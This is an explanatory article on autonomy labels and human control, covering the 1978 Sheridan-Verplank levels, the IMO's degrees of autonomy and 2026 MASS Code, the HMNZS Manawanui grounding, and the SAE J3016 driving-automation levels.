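# Autonomy labels and where human control sits in ships, cars, weapons and AI agents

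## Remote operation, supervision and independence

In engineering, autonomy is the ability of a machine or program to choose its actions without a person deciding each one. Manufacturers, regulators and researchers apply the word to ships, road vehicles, weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Many of them also grade autonomy with labels such as "Level 4". Readers cannot always tell from the word or the grade where the people are. Someone may be steering the machine from another building, asleep, or watching it and ready to stop it.

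A small underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline could work in any of three ways. Under *remote operation*, a pilot on a ship overhead watches the camera picture and steers with a joystick. Under *supervision*, the vehicle follows the pipe by itself while the pilot watches the same picture, ready to step in if it wanders off. Under *independence*, the ship's crew lowers the vehicle into the water and leaves. The vehicle follows the pipe with no link to anyone and surfaces the next morning with its recordings.

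The hull, the pipe and the finished survey could be identical under each arrangement, so watching the vehicle would not show which one was in force. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reported that there was not yet a way to determine a system's level of autonomy from its behaviour, and outlined a possible method. Existing measures worked only during design and testing. Outsiders therefore depend on what makers and operators tell them, and the usual terms are imprecise.

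"Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. Fay, Roberts and Stanton, who study how people operate such machines, divide unmanned underwater vehicles into remotely operated and autonomous ones. A vehicle can also come under more human control and still be unmanned. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* described submersibles of the late 1970s that had no cable and could only follow simple pre-programmed or target-seeking paths. It proposed a display that showed the vehicle's predicted position on top of slow video or sonar pictures, so that a person could steer by hand.

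"Autonomous" is hardly more precise. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, sets out the common military usage, in which a machine is "semiautonomous" if it stops and waits for a person, "human-supervised autonomous" if a person monitors it and can interrupt it, and "fully autonomous" if nobody can interrupt it. Weapons writers also speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), use the word more strictly. They call a process autonomous only while no operator needs to attend to it. The supervised pipeline vehicle is therefore autonomous in the military usage but not in the stricter one, though this ambiguity doesn't prove that anyone has been misled.

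### Automation, autonomy and control

*Automation*, a chapter of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a person used to do the work. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), Kaliardos, also of the FAA, treats each function as either automated, meaning that hardware and software perform it, or performed by a person. Kaliardos finds "autonomous" too subjective to help define functions.

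Rødseth and Wennersberg think the distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" is useful, and they illustrate it with a ship's autopilot. In open water, where the officer knows the way ahead will stay clear for long enough, the autopilot is autonomous with respect to safe sailing. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because the officer must keep judging whether to leave it on. If the crew connects it to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm early enough, it becomes autonomous again. The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, so the label depends on whether the officer can safely stop paying attention.

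A claim of autonomy is incomplete unless it specifies a function and conditions. Scharre illustrates this with a toaster and a land mine, which both use simple switches and operate without human involvement once set. A crewed machine can also have autonomous functions. Scharre's example is a military aircraft whose collision-avoidance system takes over when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

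A machine's capability is also separate from its independence. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of failure were too serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly separates a software agent's autonomy from its capability, treating autonomy as the developer's choice.

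Outsiders most need to know how free a system is from control, so it helps to define control itself, which the philosopher Wheeler takes to be the central notion in machine autonomy. A *control action* is one step in running a system: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. The *controller* is the person or software that determines that step. A *mode* is the arrangement of controllers at a given moment, and it can change several times in one trip. Every system also has *operating limits*, which are the conditions its designers built it for, and a *fallback*, which is what happens, and who acts, when the system leaves those limits. Under the international standard that Rødseth and Wennersberg cite, the term "fallback" applies to a ship only when the software and the people together can no longer keep it within its operating limits, so a planned handover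 to an officer does not count.

### The ten levels of 1978

Most of today's numbered autonomy scales descend from research on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of these vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, and asked how a person and a computer might divide the work. Their list of ten possible divisions, paraphrased below, became the most familiar part of the report.

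| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision that the person has already made | The whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Helps with the options and suggests one | Choosing, with freedom to ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it on approval | Approval |
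| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice, then performs it | A veto, if used in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Knowing what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Nothing certain |

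In the right-hand column, the person's say over the action shrinks from level 1 to level 6. At levels 7 to 9 the person has no say, and only the reporting varies. Level 10 adds the question of whether to do the job at all. Rødseth and Wennersberg also divide the scale after level 6, with the human effectively in control up to that point and the automation in control from level 7. They interpret the lower levels as different ways for an operator to stay in charge, not as levels of autonomy.

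The value of the veto at level 6 depends on how much time the person has to use it. Under the 1978 wording, the person had plenty of time to stop the action. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens changed this to a restricted time when they restated the list in 2000.

Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, made a larger change by rating four functions separately, each from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. It did so because the ten levels mostly describe how a decision gets made. On the pipeline vehicle, the four functions would be sweeping the sonar, working out that a bright line is the pipe and that it bends left, choosing to turn, and running the thrusters. Software might do the first two entirely while a pilot does the rest.

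Rating each function separately lets people write rules that a single rating for the whole machine could not express. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended high automation of decisions for tasks with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended that software at most suggest a preferred option, unless designers could prevent specific harms such as lost vigilance and fading skills. Levels work fairly well for stating this kind of rule, which limits the automation of one function under one set of conditions.

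### What a single number leaves out

A level on Sheridan's scale describes a single decision, and applying it to a whole vehicle causes confusion. A US Defense Science Board task force, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, complained that readers often took the scale to mean that a vehicle operates at a single level and that the levels are steps of increasing difficulty. The task force advised the Pentagon to stop debating how to define levels. It pointed out that a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and that a person and a computer can share each one differently at a given time.

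An invented example makes the loss visible. Three pipeline vehicles receive scores on the 1978 scale for one function, choosing the next move.

| Vehicle and stage | Level | Who chooses the next move | Who can stop it | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, whole dive | 6 | Software | The pilot on the ship overhead | 30 seconds |
| B, whole dive | 6 | Software | An engineer ashore; the ship's crew cannot | 30 seconds |
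| C, launch | 1 | The pilot | The pilot | At once |
| C, near the ship | 6 | Software | The pilot | 30 seconds |
| C, out of range | 7 | Software | Nobody until it returns | None |

Vehicles A and B have the same score, but if B heads for a diver, the crew who can see the diver have to telephone someone to intervene. Vehicle C has three scores in one dive, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise level 7 even if an inspector who saw only the launch had correctly recorded level 1.

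Rating all four functions and then combining the ratings into one number does not help. Suppose that each function is graded from 1 to 10, with the scores listed in the order gathering, analysing, deciding, acting. One vehicle scores (9, 9, 2, 2) because it finds and maps the pipe but leaves nearly every move to the pilot. Another scores (2, 2, 9, 9) because people tell it where the pipe is, and it then chooses and makes its own moves. Each scores higher than the other on two functions, so they have no natural order, but a single scale must still rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Averaging gives both 5.5, although a person decides in one case and software in the other. The average is meaningless anyway, since nothing makes the step from 2 to 3 the same size as the step from 8 to 9. A ten-level scale must also fit 10,000 possible profiles into ten levels. Bradshaw and colleagues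 make the general objection that the levels "aren't consistently ordinal".

Kaliardos does a similar count for the car industry's six levels. It starts with three functions: speed control, steering and responding to hazards. Each has a normal and a fallback form, which gives six. Each of those may or may not include judging whether conditions are suitable, which gives twelve, and separating decisions from actions gives 24. If each of the 24 could be assigned independently to a person or to software, there would be 2²⁴ arrangements, nearly 17 million. Most would be silly, and Kaliardos grants that not every combination matters, but even a tiny fraction would be far too many for six labels.

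*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, quotes a 2013 report by an aviation working group on airlines that had written a simple hierarchy of automation levels into their policies. After training and flying with it, several concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently and in different combinations. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Kaliardos draws on the same report, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The report shows that the hierarchy did not fit the cockpit, but not that its labels deceived anyone.

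Wickens (2017) defends levels in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of the objections to its use in design. A 2014 review by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and supported using the degree of automation to predict how people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that only four of the 18 used anyone but students. Those four show no consistent pattern, with a rank correlation between automation and routine performance of −0.816 in one study, zero in two, and 1 in the last. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple work. But this dispute is about forecasting human performance, and a scale could forecast an operator's workload perfectly without showing who can stop the vehicle.

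### Locating the control

A numbered autonomy level leaves out who determines the action, who can veto it, who is watching, where they are watching from, how much time they have, and who is responsible for the action.

At level 6, software determines the action and a person can veto it. Software can also hold the veto, but the FAA standard advises against automation that can block a user's action with no means of override, except where the user has no time to decide. The exception seems meant for cases like the aircraft that takes over from a disoriented pilot.

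Someone who can see images from a vehicle but cannot send it commands is only an observer, whatever their job title. Even when they have a working stop button, "monitoring" may mean watching a screen or waiting for an alarm. Kaliardos examined the FAA's own categories for air taxis and could find no clear boundary between active and passive monitoring.

Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that moving the crew ashore doesn't change the definition of autonomy, only how long an operator needs to respond. They define the maximum response time, T_MR, as the time an operator needs to grasp the situation and safely take control. They compare this with the minimum deadline, T_DL, which is how far ahead the software can reliably predict that no operator will be needed. An operator can safely look away only while T_DL > T_MR. They guess that T_MR is under a minute for an operator in a shore control room.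 If the crew is asleep on an ocean passage and nobody ashore is covering, it might be 20 minutes, in which time a ship at 15 knots covers five nautical miles. Their argument assumes a working link to shore. If the link fails, the operator ashore can't take control at all, though an officer on the bridge still could.

Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to give a machine. But the person responsible may not have been able to act. While the crew sleeps, the captain is still responsible for the ship, even though for up to 20 minutes only the software can turn it.

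## Ships: from four degrees of autonomy to a list of who does what

The safety rules for merchant ships were written for ships with crews living aboard. In 2017, classification societies, the private bodies that write technical rules for ships and inspect them, searched their joint resolutions for any that required a person on the ship. They found 191, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper from the societies' international association, IACS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had the same problem with its treaties. In 2018 it set up a "regulatory scoping exercise" to find out which treaty provisions would obstruct autonomous ships. The IMO gave the governments doing the review four "degrees of autonomy", rough types of ship to test each provision against.

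| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers aboard, helped by automated processes that may at times run unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | Yes |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own software | Not specified |

The degrees mix two questions, who makes the decisions and whether the crew is aboard. Degree Two moves the decisions ashore. Degree Three removes the crew but leaves the decisions ashore. Software takes over the decisions only at Degree Four. Remotely operated ships are therefore Degree Two or Three, while a ship that steers itself across an ocean with an officer on the bridge is only Degree One.

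Some ships also fit two degrees at once. If software steers a crewed ship overnight, the ship matches Degree One, because seafarers are aboard and ready to take over, and Degree Four, because software makes the decisions. A crewless ship that steers itself while somebody ashore watches could be Degree Three or Degree Four.

The mixture made some sense for the IMO's purpose, because a rule that someone must close a valve by hand can't be followed when nobody is aboard, no matter who is steering. Crossley (2026) points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice to shipowners from the insurer West P&I, that the IMO designed the degrees for this review and never meant them to classify ships in service.

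The exercise ended in May 2021. Reviewers had found the same terms unclear in many treaties. They could not tell who would count as the "master" of a ship with nobody aboard, or whether a remote operator was a seafarer, which matters because the rules on training, certificates and hours of rest apply to seafarers. The degrees did not resolve these questions. Degree Three, for example, puts the operator ashore but leaves open whether that operator is the master. The IMO suggested filling the gaps with a new code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", but the code it adopted five years later does not sort ships into degrees.

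### From whole ships to functions

The degrees had not worked well even for the governments using them. In comments to the IMO's safety committee, IACS (2021) noted that the reviewing states had developed their own assumptions and interpretations. IACS asked the IMO to re-evaluate the degrees by function, and to write requirements for each function in which software replaces a person or someone ashore replaces someone aboard. For example, a camera system that replaces the lookout and an engineer ashore who runs the pumps would have separate requirements.

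IACS also wanted any definition of autonomy to start with how people and machines share four phases of a task: situational awareness, analysis of alternatives, decision-making and action. These phases nearly match the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had rated separately in 2000.

In the same document, IACS declined to support a draft vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) because it found the line between "automatic" and "autonomous" unclear. The published version, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022), draws that line at verification. Automatic equipment can function without human control under specified conditions. Autonomous equipment must also have been designed and verified to run without human assistance. In a note, ISO advises against using "autonomy" without the process, period or conditions it refers to. ISO makes an exception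 for general expressions such as "autonomous ship system", which is unfortunate because outsiders mostly see those expressions.

ISO separates "uncrewed", meaning no crew aboard, from "unmanned", meaning no people at all, so a ferry full of passengers could be uncrewed. It also names four things an operator might be doing:

- *Direct control* means setting one particular item, such as a waypoint.
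- *Tactical control* means changing, say, the minimum distance at which the ship may pass others, and letting the software plan the manoeuvre.
- *Strategic control* means giving standing instructions to a whole fleet.
- *Monitoring* means watching without influencing any process the ship needs.

### Constrained autonomy

Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that software that works right up to its operating limits needs a person the moment it crosses them. Suppose a ship's navigation software is designed for winds up to 40 knots. At 39 knots and rising it still steers correctly, but it may not keep doing so for the minute that an operator ashore needs to take over. The software therefore has to alert the operator earlier, while its minimum deadline T_DL is still longer than the operator's response time T_MR. Rødseth and Wennersberg call this *constrained autonomy*, because the software is limited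 to some of the conditions in which it could technically work.

The operator's job then depends on the conditions. Within the narrower set, the software has control and the operator can do something else until an alarm sounds. Between that set and the full operating limits, the software can still steer, but the operator is in charge and must keep paying attention because the software cannot reliably estimate how long it can continue. Outside the limits, the operator must be able to act at once.

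On this account, autonomy is a yes-or-no matter of whether the operator can safely look away from a given function at a given moment, so it has no levels. Rødseth and Wennersberg contrast this with the many numbered scales for ships. Lloyd's Register has seven levels, the classification society DNV has five for navigation, and the commission that regulates the Rhine has six, which follow the structure of the SAE levels for cars. The meaning of "level 4" on a ship therefore depends on which scale is being used.

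They also doubt that anyone will want the "full autonomy" at the top of most scales. An owner has to tell the ship where to go and may change the instructions on the way. The law will require a captain somewhere, with some control. Parts eventually break, and people have to recover the ship. If a control room exists anyway, leaving the hard situations to the people in it usually costs less than developing software for all of them.

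Their yes-or-no test seems right for one function at one moment, but a ship's autonomy can still vary by degree. If one ship can safely sail unattended for nine-tenths of a voyage and another for one-tenth, the first is more autonomous in the ordinary sense. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that such differences exist and doubt only that a number can easily measure them. A year earlier, in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, Rødseth (2022) had drawn the same distinction between full and constrained autonomy and still turned it into a set of levels, based on how owners would probably divide the crew between ship and shore.

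A planned ore carrier comes close to constrained autonomy. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the classification society ABS, a Korean shipowner, a shipyard and a navigation company are studying a bridge for the ship that the crew would leave empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean. The companies call it a "conditional unmanned bridge".

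### What the MASS Code contains

In May 2026 the IMO (2026) adopted the non-mandatory International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, if they have autonomous or remote functions and the flag state's administration finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for them. It excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service.

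The definitions are based on the single control action, which can be any of four steps similar to the phases that IACS had listed. An "agent" is the human or software responsible for performing or supervising a control action. Equipment counts as "autonomous" if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention.

The preamble reserves the term MASS for ships on which autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew aboard would otherwise do, so extra automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. "Augments" is broad, since a collision-warning display augments the lookout on plenty of ordinary ships. Borderline cases will probably depend more on the flag administration's judgement than on the definition.

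A compliant ship carries a certificate with a record attached. The record includes a summary of how tasks are allocated and a list of the shore control rooms, or remote operations centres, that may operate the ship. Each centre needs a certificate for every ship it handles. If an administration has approved a centre's operators to control one ship and the owner adds a second, the administration may have to reconsider the assumptions behind its approval.

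Each autonomous or remote function has its own operating limits, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope" that covers both software and people. When one function leaves its limits but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state". When the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a planned fallback state and notify the crew and the remote operators.

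Paragraph 8.6.2 is the closest the Code comes to replacing the degrees. For each mode of operation, the owner's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software agents have them, who supervises them and how, where the agents are, and which other systems and people take part. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, and the documents should describe how it changes and on what criteria.

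Under paragraph 8.7, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode and have the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators should get "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. This answers part of the puzzle from 2021, since the master is always a person, but the paragraph doesn't specify where that person must be. The definitions don't settle whether a remote operator is a seafarer. They describe a remote operator only as a qualified person employed or engaged to operate the ship from a remote operations centre.

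### One voyage under paragraph 8.6.2

A hypothetical container ship sails overnight between two ports with six people aboard, including the master. Its owner might fill in the description as follows.

| Phase and function | Status | Who decides, and where | Who supervises, and where | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port: navigation | Conventional | Master, on the bridge | Master, on the bridge | Harbour pilot, tugs |
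| Coastal waters: navigation | Remotely operated | Remote operator, ashore | Officer of the watch, on the bridge | Radio link, traffic service |
| Open sea: navigation | Autonomous | Software, aboard | Remote operator, ashore, who responds to alarms | Radar, satellite link |
| Open sea, link lost: navigation | Autonomous | Software, aboard | Master, asleep in a cabin with an alarm | Radar |
| Whole voyage: engine room | Autonomous | Software, aboard | Duty engineer, aboard, on call | Engine sensors |

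Under the old scheme, the ship would leave port at Degree One and follow the coast at Degree Two. In the open sea it would be at Degree One or Degree Four, depending on whether one gave more weight to the sleeping crew or to the active software. No degree would show that the engine room was under a separate arrangement all night. The table is also more useful in an emergency. It shows that a coastguard officer who wants the ship to change course at three in the morning should call the operations centre, unless the link has failed, in which case someone has to wake the master.

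The five items in paragraph 8.6.2 do not include time, and the row for the lost link shows why that matters. Suppose the ship's radar reliably picks up other vessels at 10 nautical miles, and the ship and an oncoming vessel are each doing 15 knots. They approach each other at 30 knots, so the software has 20 minutes of warning. That is enough for a remote operator who needs one minute, but not for a sleeping master who needs 20, because the warning time (T_DL) has to be longer than the time the person needs (T_MR).

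Slowing the ship to 10 knots would reduce the closing speed to 25 knots and extend the warning to 24 minutes, which is just enough. But an oncoming ferry at 20 knots would cut the warning to 20 minutes. The owner would do better to have the alarm wake the master as soon as the link fails, rather than when another ship appears. "Ample time" in paragraph 8.7 covers the problem in principle, but the paragraph gives no number or method for calculating one.

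### Can a ship be autonomous if a person must be able to intervene?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the required human oversight and control seems to contradict the Code's definition of an autonomous ship, and questions whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice. Friedman worked from an advanced draft, which defined autonomy by the absence of human assistance. The adopted definition is narrower and concerns who determines a control action. A person can have the power to overrule a decision without making it. The invented voyage satisfies both the definition and the duty to intervene, because the software chooses every course change in the open sea and the operator ashore could overrule any of them but doesn't.

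The objection is stronger against paragraph 8.7.2, which says the responsible crew and operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions. On a strict reading, nobody could rely on a sleeping master, and autonomy would lose much of its practical value. On a looser reading, "prepared" could include being 20 minutes away, as long as the software can look further ahead than that. Flag administrations will have to choose between the two readings, and the ore carrier's designers would presumably prefer the looser one.

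Friedman also finds it unclear whether a ship steered by a computer ashore, with no human operator, would count as remotely operated. The adopted text leaves this open because it defines remote operation as operation from outside the ship. ISO calls such a computer an "autonomous remote controller". Paragraph 8.6.2 suits this case well because it treats the kind of agent and the agent's location as separate entries. An owner could write "software, ashore" without anyone having to argue about whether the ship was remote or autonomous.

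The definition of the ship is a worse fit. A MASS is still "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", almost exactly the wording of the 2018 exercise. But the Code also covers a ship that takes every rudder order from a person ashore, which depends on human interaction all the time. The word "degree" also encourages readers to look for a scale that the IMO has abandoned. It could harmlessly mean that some ships have more autonomous functions than others, or have them for more of the voyage, but the IMO could easily have written that instead.

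### The degrees in use after 2021

A month after the Code's adoption, Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, complained that people still explained autonomous ships through the four degrees, and argued that a degree makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, calls autonomy "a continuum", which has a similar problem because it also arranges ships along a single line, though Kei adds that autonomy still relies on people aboard or ashore. The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) described the Code as a framework for "crewless vessels", although the Code also applies to single functions on ships with people aboard. The wording is loose, but there is no sign that anyone acted on it.

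The evidence about shipowners is better. Crossley wrote in early May 2026, just before the adoption, that owners were having to state a vessel's "degree of autonomy" on forms, which was creating uncertainty about conventional ships. Much of the misunderstanding came from Degree One, because automated processes and decision support are standard across the world's fleet. Crossley advised owners to answer "Not applicable" for a normally crewed ship with no remote control or autonomous navigation. An owner who entered "One" for an ordinary ship with an autopilot would therefore have been wrong, even though that answer fit the wording of the definition.

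The notice mentions "recent cases" but does not describe any, and it reports no false declaration or loss. The report is credible because an insurer's head of loss prevention is well placed to hear about such confusion, but it does not show that the label misled a particular owner.

Forms and habits have some years to change before the rules become binding. The IMO first aimed for a voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. According to IACS, it postponed the mandatory code in May 2024 until 2032, and the voluntary one that December until 2026. The voluntary Code took effect on 1 July 2026. An "experience-building phase" comes next, in which administrations and companies will try the Code, and the IMO can use what they learn in the mandatory version.

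### HMNZS Manawanui

An accurate list of modes doesn't help people much if they are wrong about which mode their ship is in. On 5 October 2024 HMNZS *Manawanui*, a crewed ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, was surveying uncharted water beside a reef off Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people aboard. It steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in different directions. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs what happened from the bridge recorder.

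| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, towards land |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on from about this time |
| 18:14:47 | The bridge tries to turn to starboard, and the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | The officer in charge of the ship reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern, again without effect |
| 18:17:00 | The thrusters are at full power and still pushing ahead |
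| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:19:30 | The ship comes almost to a standstill |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains control of the thrusters |
| 18:46:45 | The captain gives the order to prepare to abandon ship |

The autopilot was still engaged, but the crew thought the thrusters had failed. The ship struck the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn. The drill for a thruster failure begins with taking the ship out of autopilot, so the crew should have disengaged it even with the wrong diagnosis, but nobody did so until almost ten minutes after the ship had struck. When they tried to stop, each increase in power went to thrusters that were still pointing ahead, and the ship sped up from about 6 knots. The inquiry found no evidence of a steering or control failure.

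After the first impact the ship travelled another 365 metres, striking the reef several times. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) had given the distance as 635 metres. The later figure is the plausible one, because even at a constant 10.7 knots the ship would have covered only about 500 metres in the 91 seconds. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

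The inquiry put the direct cause down to a series of human errors and named twelve factors that had made the grounding more likely:

- training and experience
- planning of the military survey
- orders, instructions and procedures
- operational risk management
- force generation, meaning the work of getting a ship and its crew ready
- operational release, meaning formal approval to carry out a type of task
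- supervision
- violations of existing orders
- haste
- leadership
- distraction and interruption
- "hollowness", the navy's term for gaps in its staffing

Several of these are relevant to why nobody thought of the autopilot. Neither the captain nor the officer supervising the bridge held the navy's endorsement for this particular ship, and the supervisor had not finished the thruster courses. The officer in charge of the ship held an endorsement, but the inquiry concluded that this officer had not completed the training required for it. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45. The Chief of Navy accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations in comments published in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026).

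The crew did not know which steering mode was active, and no autonomy label had misled them. For almost thirteen minutes the autopilot controlled the heading while the people on the bridge believed that they did, or that the machinery had broken. The MASS Code does not apply to naval ships, but even if the navy had filled in paragraph 8.6.2 perfectly, with one row for hand steering and one for autopilot, the crew would have been reading the hand steering row while the ship was on autopilot.

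## Cars: the SAE levels and driver assistance sold as self-driving

People who buy a car that can steer itself on a motorway often have no training in how it does so, unlike the officers on HMNZS *Manawanui*, who had at least some training in how their ship steered. The feature's name may be the first thing buyers learn about it. Engineers and regulators usually describe such features using the six numbered levels in J3016, a standard first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers.

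SAE International developed the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with ISO. Its main changes were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International (2021). No later edition seems to have replaced it. *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (FAME, 2025), an entry in a European glossary, lists it as the "current consensus", and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of J3016 and its critics, still uses it.

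### The driving task and the six levels

J3016 divides up the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything someone must do in real time to drive in traffic. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or the horn. Deciding where to go and when to leave is not part of the task, so a passenger who types in an address isn't driving.

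SAE calls a feature's operating limits its "operational design domain", which might be motorways in fair weather. When the feature fails or reaches those limits, the fallback is either for a person to take over the driving or for a person or the software to bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition". Unlike on ships, a planned handover counts as fallback, for example when a traffic jam clears and the car prompts its user to drive.

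| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Software does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Software | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Software | Software | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
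| 4, High Driving Automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Software | Software | Software | Any road and conditions that a typical driver could manage |

The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature might steer for an hour without correction, but the person is still the driver throughout and must notice whatever the software misses. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can sleep.

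An SAE level describes the feature in use, not the car. SAE gives the example of a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner could use all four on the way to work and drive the remaining streets at Level 0. Calling it "a Level 4 car" therefore doesn't specify the level in use at a given moment, and SAE recommends different wording for a car that has a feature and a car that is using it.

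A level also means little unless you know the conditions the system is designed for. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build than one of these shuttles.

SAE advises against "self-driving" because people use it both for cars with no driver and for cars whose software does any part of the driving. It also advises against "unmanned", which it considers as ambiguous for cars as for underwater vehicles. It discourages "control" unless the writer specifies what kind, because the word has different meanings in engineering and law.

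### Whether the person can take over

J3016 locates control fairly well. Each level specifies who should be driving and who should act when the software cannot. It also partly specifies the user's veto. At Levels 1 to 3, the feature should disengage as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, for instance in the middle of a tight bend, and some cars may give passengers no way to drive.

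But these are the roles the design calls for, whatever people actually do. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and SAE gives the example of a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep but is still, by definition, the "fallback-ready user". SAE also accepts that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to the design intent.

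J3016 also sets no exact warning time. A Level 3 feature must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the user to take over. As on a ship, the warning time has to exceed the person's response time. At 60 mph, a car covers about 270 metres in ten seconds. That might be plenty of time for somebody reading a message, but it might not be enough for somebody who has climbed into the back.

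Kim and colleagues cite Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) for the objection that Level 3 takes too little account of the driver's actual authority and involvement. Sheridan had also co-written the ten levels of 1978. Under the definition, the user is expected to respond appropriately, but the level stays the same however often users fail to. SAE could reply that J3016 is a vocabulary that imposes no requirements, and that a car may have a separate "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane if nobody responds. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a buyer much. The strategy is optional and lies outside the levels, so two Level 3 cars could behave quite differently when the user is asleep.

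### Ladders and loopholes

Kim and colleagues report that Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) criticize the SAE levels in J3016 for implying that automation increases linearly, that software directly replaces human tasks, and that more automation is better.

SAE describes the levels in J3016 as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names and Level 4 is not better than Level 3. It also forbids fractions such as 2.5. Manufacturers haven't taken much notice, and Kim and colleagues found suppliers promoting "L2+" systems.

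The denial is only half convincing. The levels do have an order, since each one from 1 to 5 gives the software everything in the level before it and adds something. SAE itself refers to a "step-wise progression through the levels" when explaining how it adapted an earlier German scheme. But a higher level is not necessarily better or technically harder to achieve, as the airport shuttle shows. SAE gets its sequence by leaving out most of the millions of possible arrangements that Kaliardos counted, including ones in which a person and the software steer together.

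Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, has criticised how companies use the levels. A company testing software that it hopes will eventually drive alone may escape rules for testing automated vehicles if it calls the software Level 2 because a test driver is watching. J3016 explicitly classifies a feature that its designers intend for Level 4 as Level 4, even while a test driver supervises it. But only the company really knows what it intends, so a regulator that relies on the level is relying on the company's description of its own plans.

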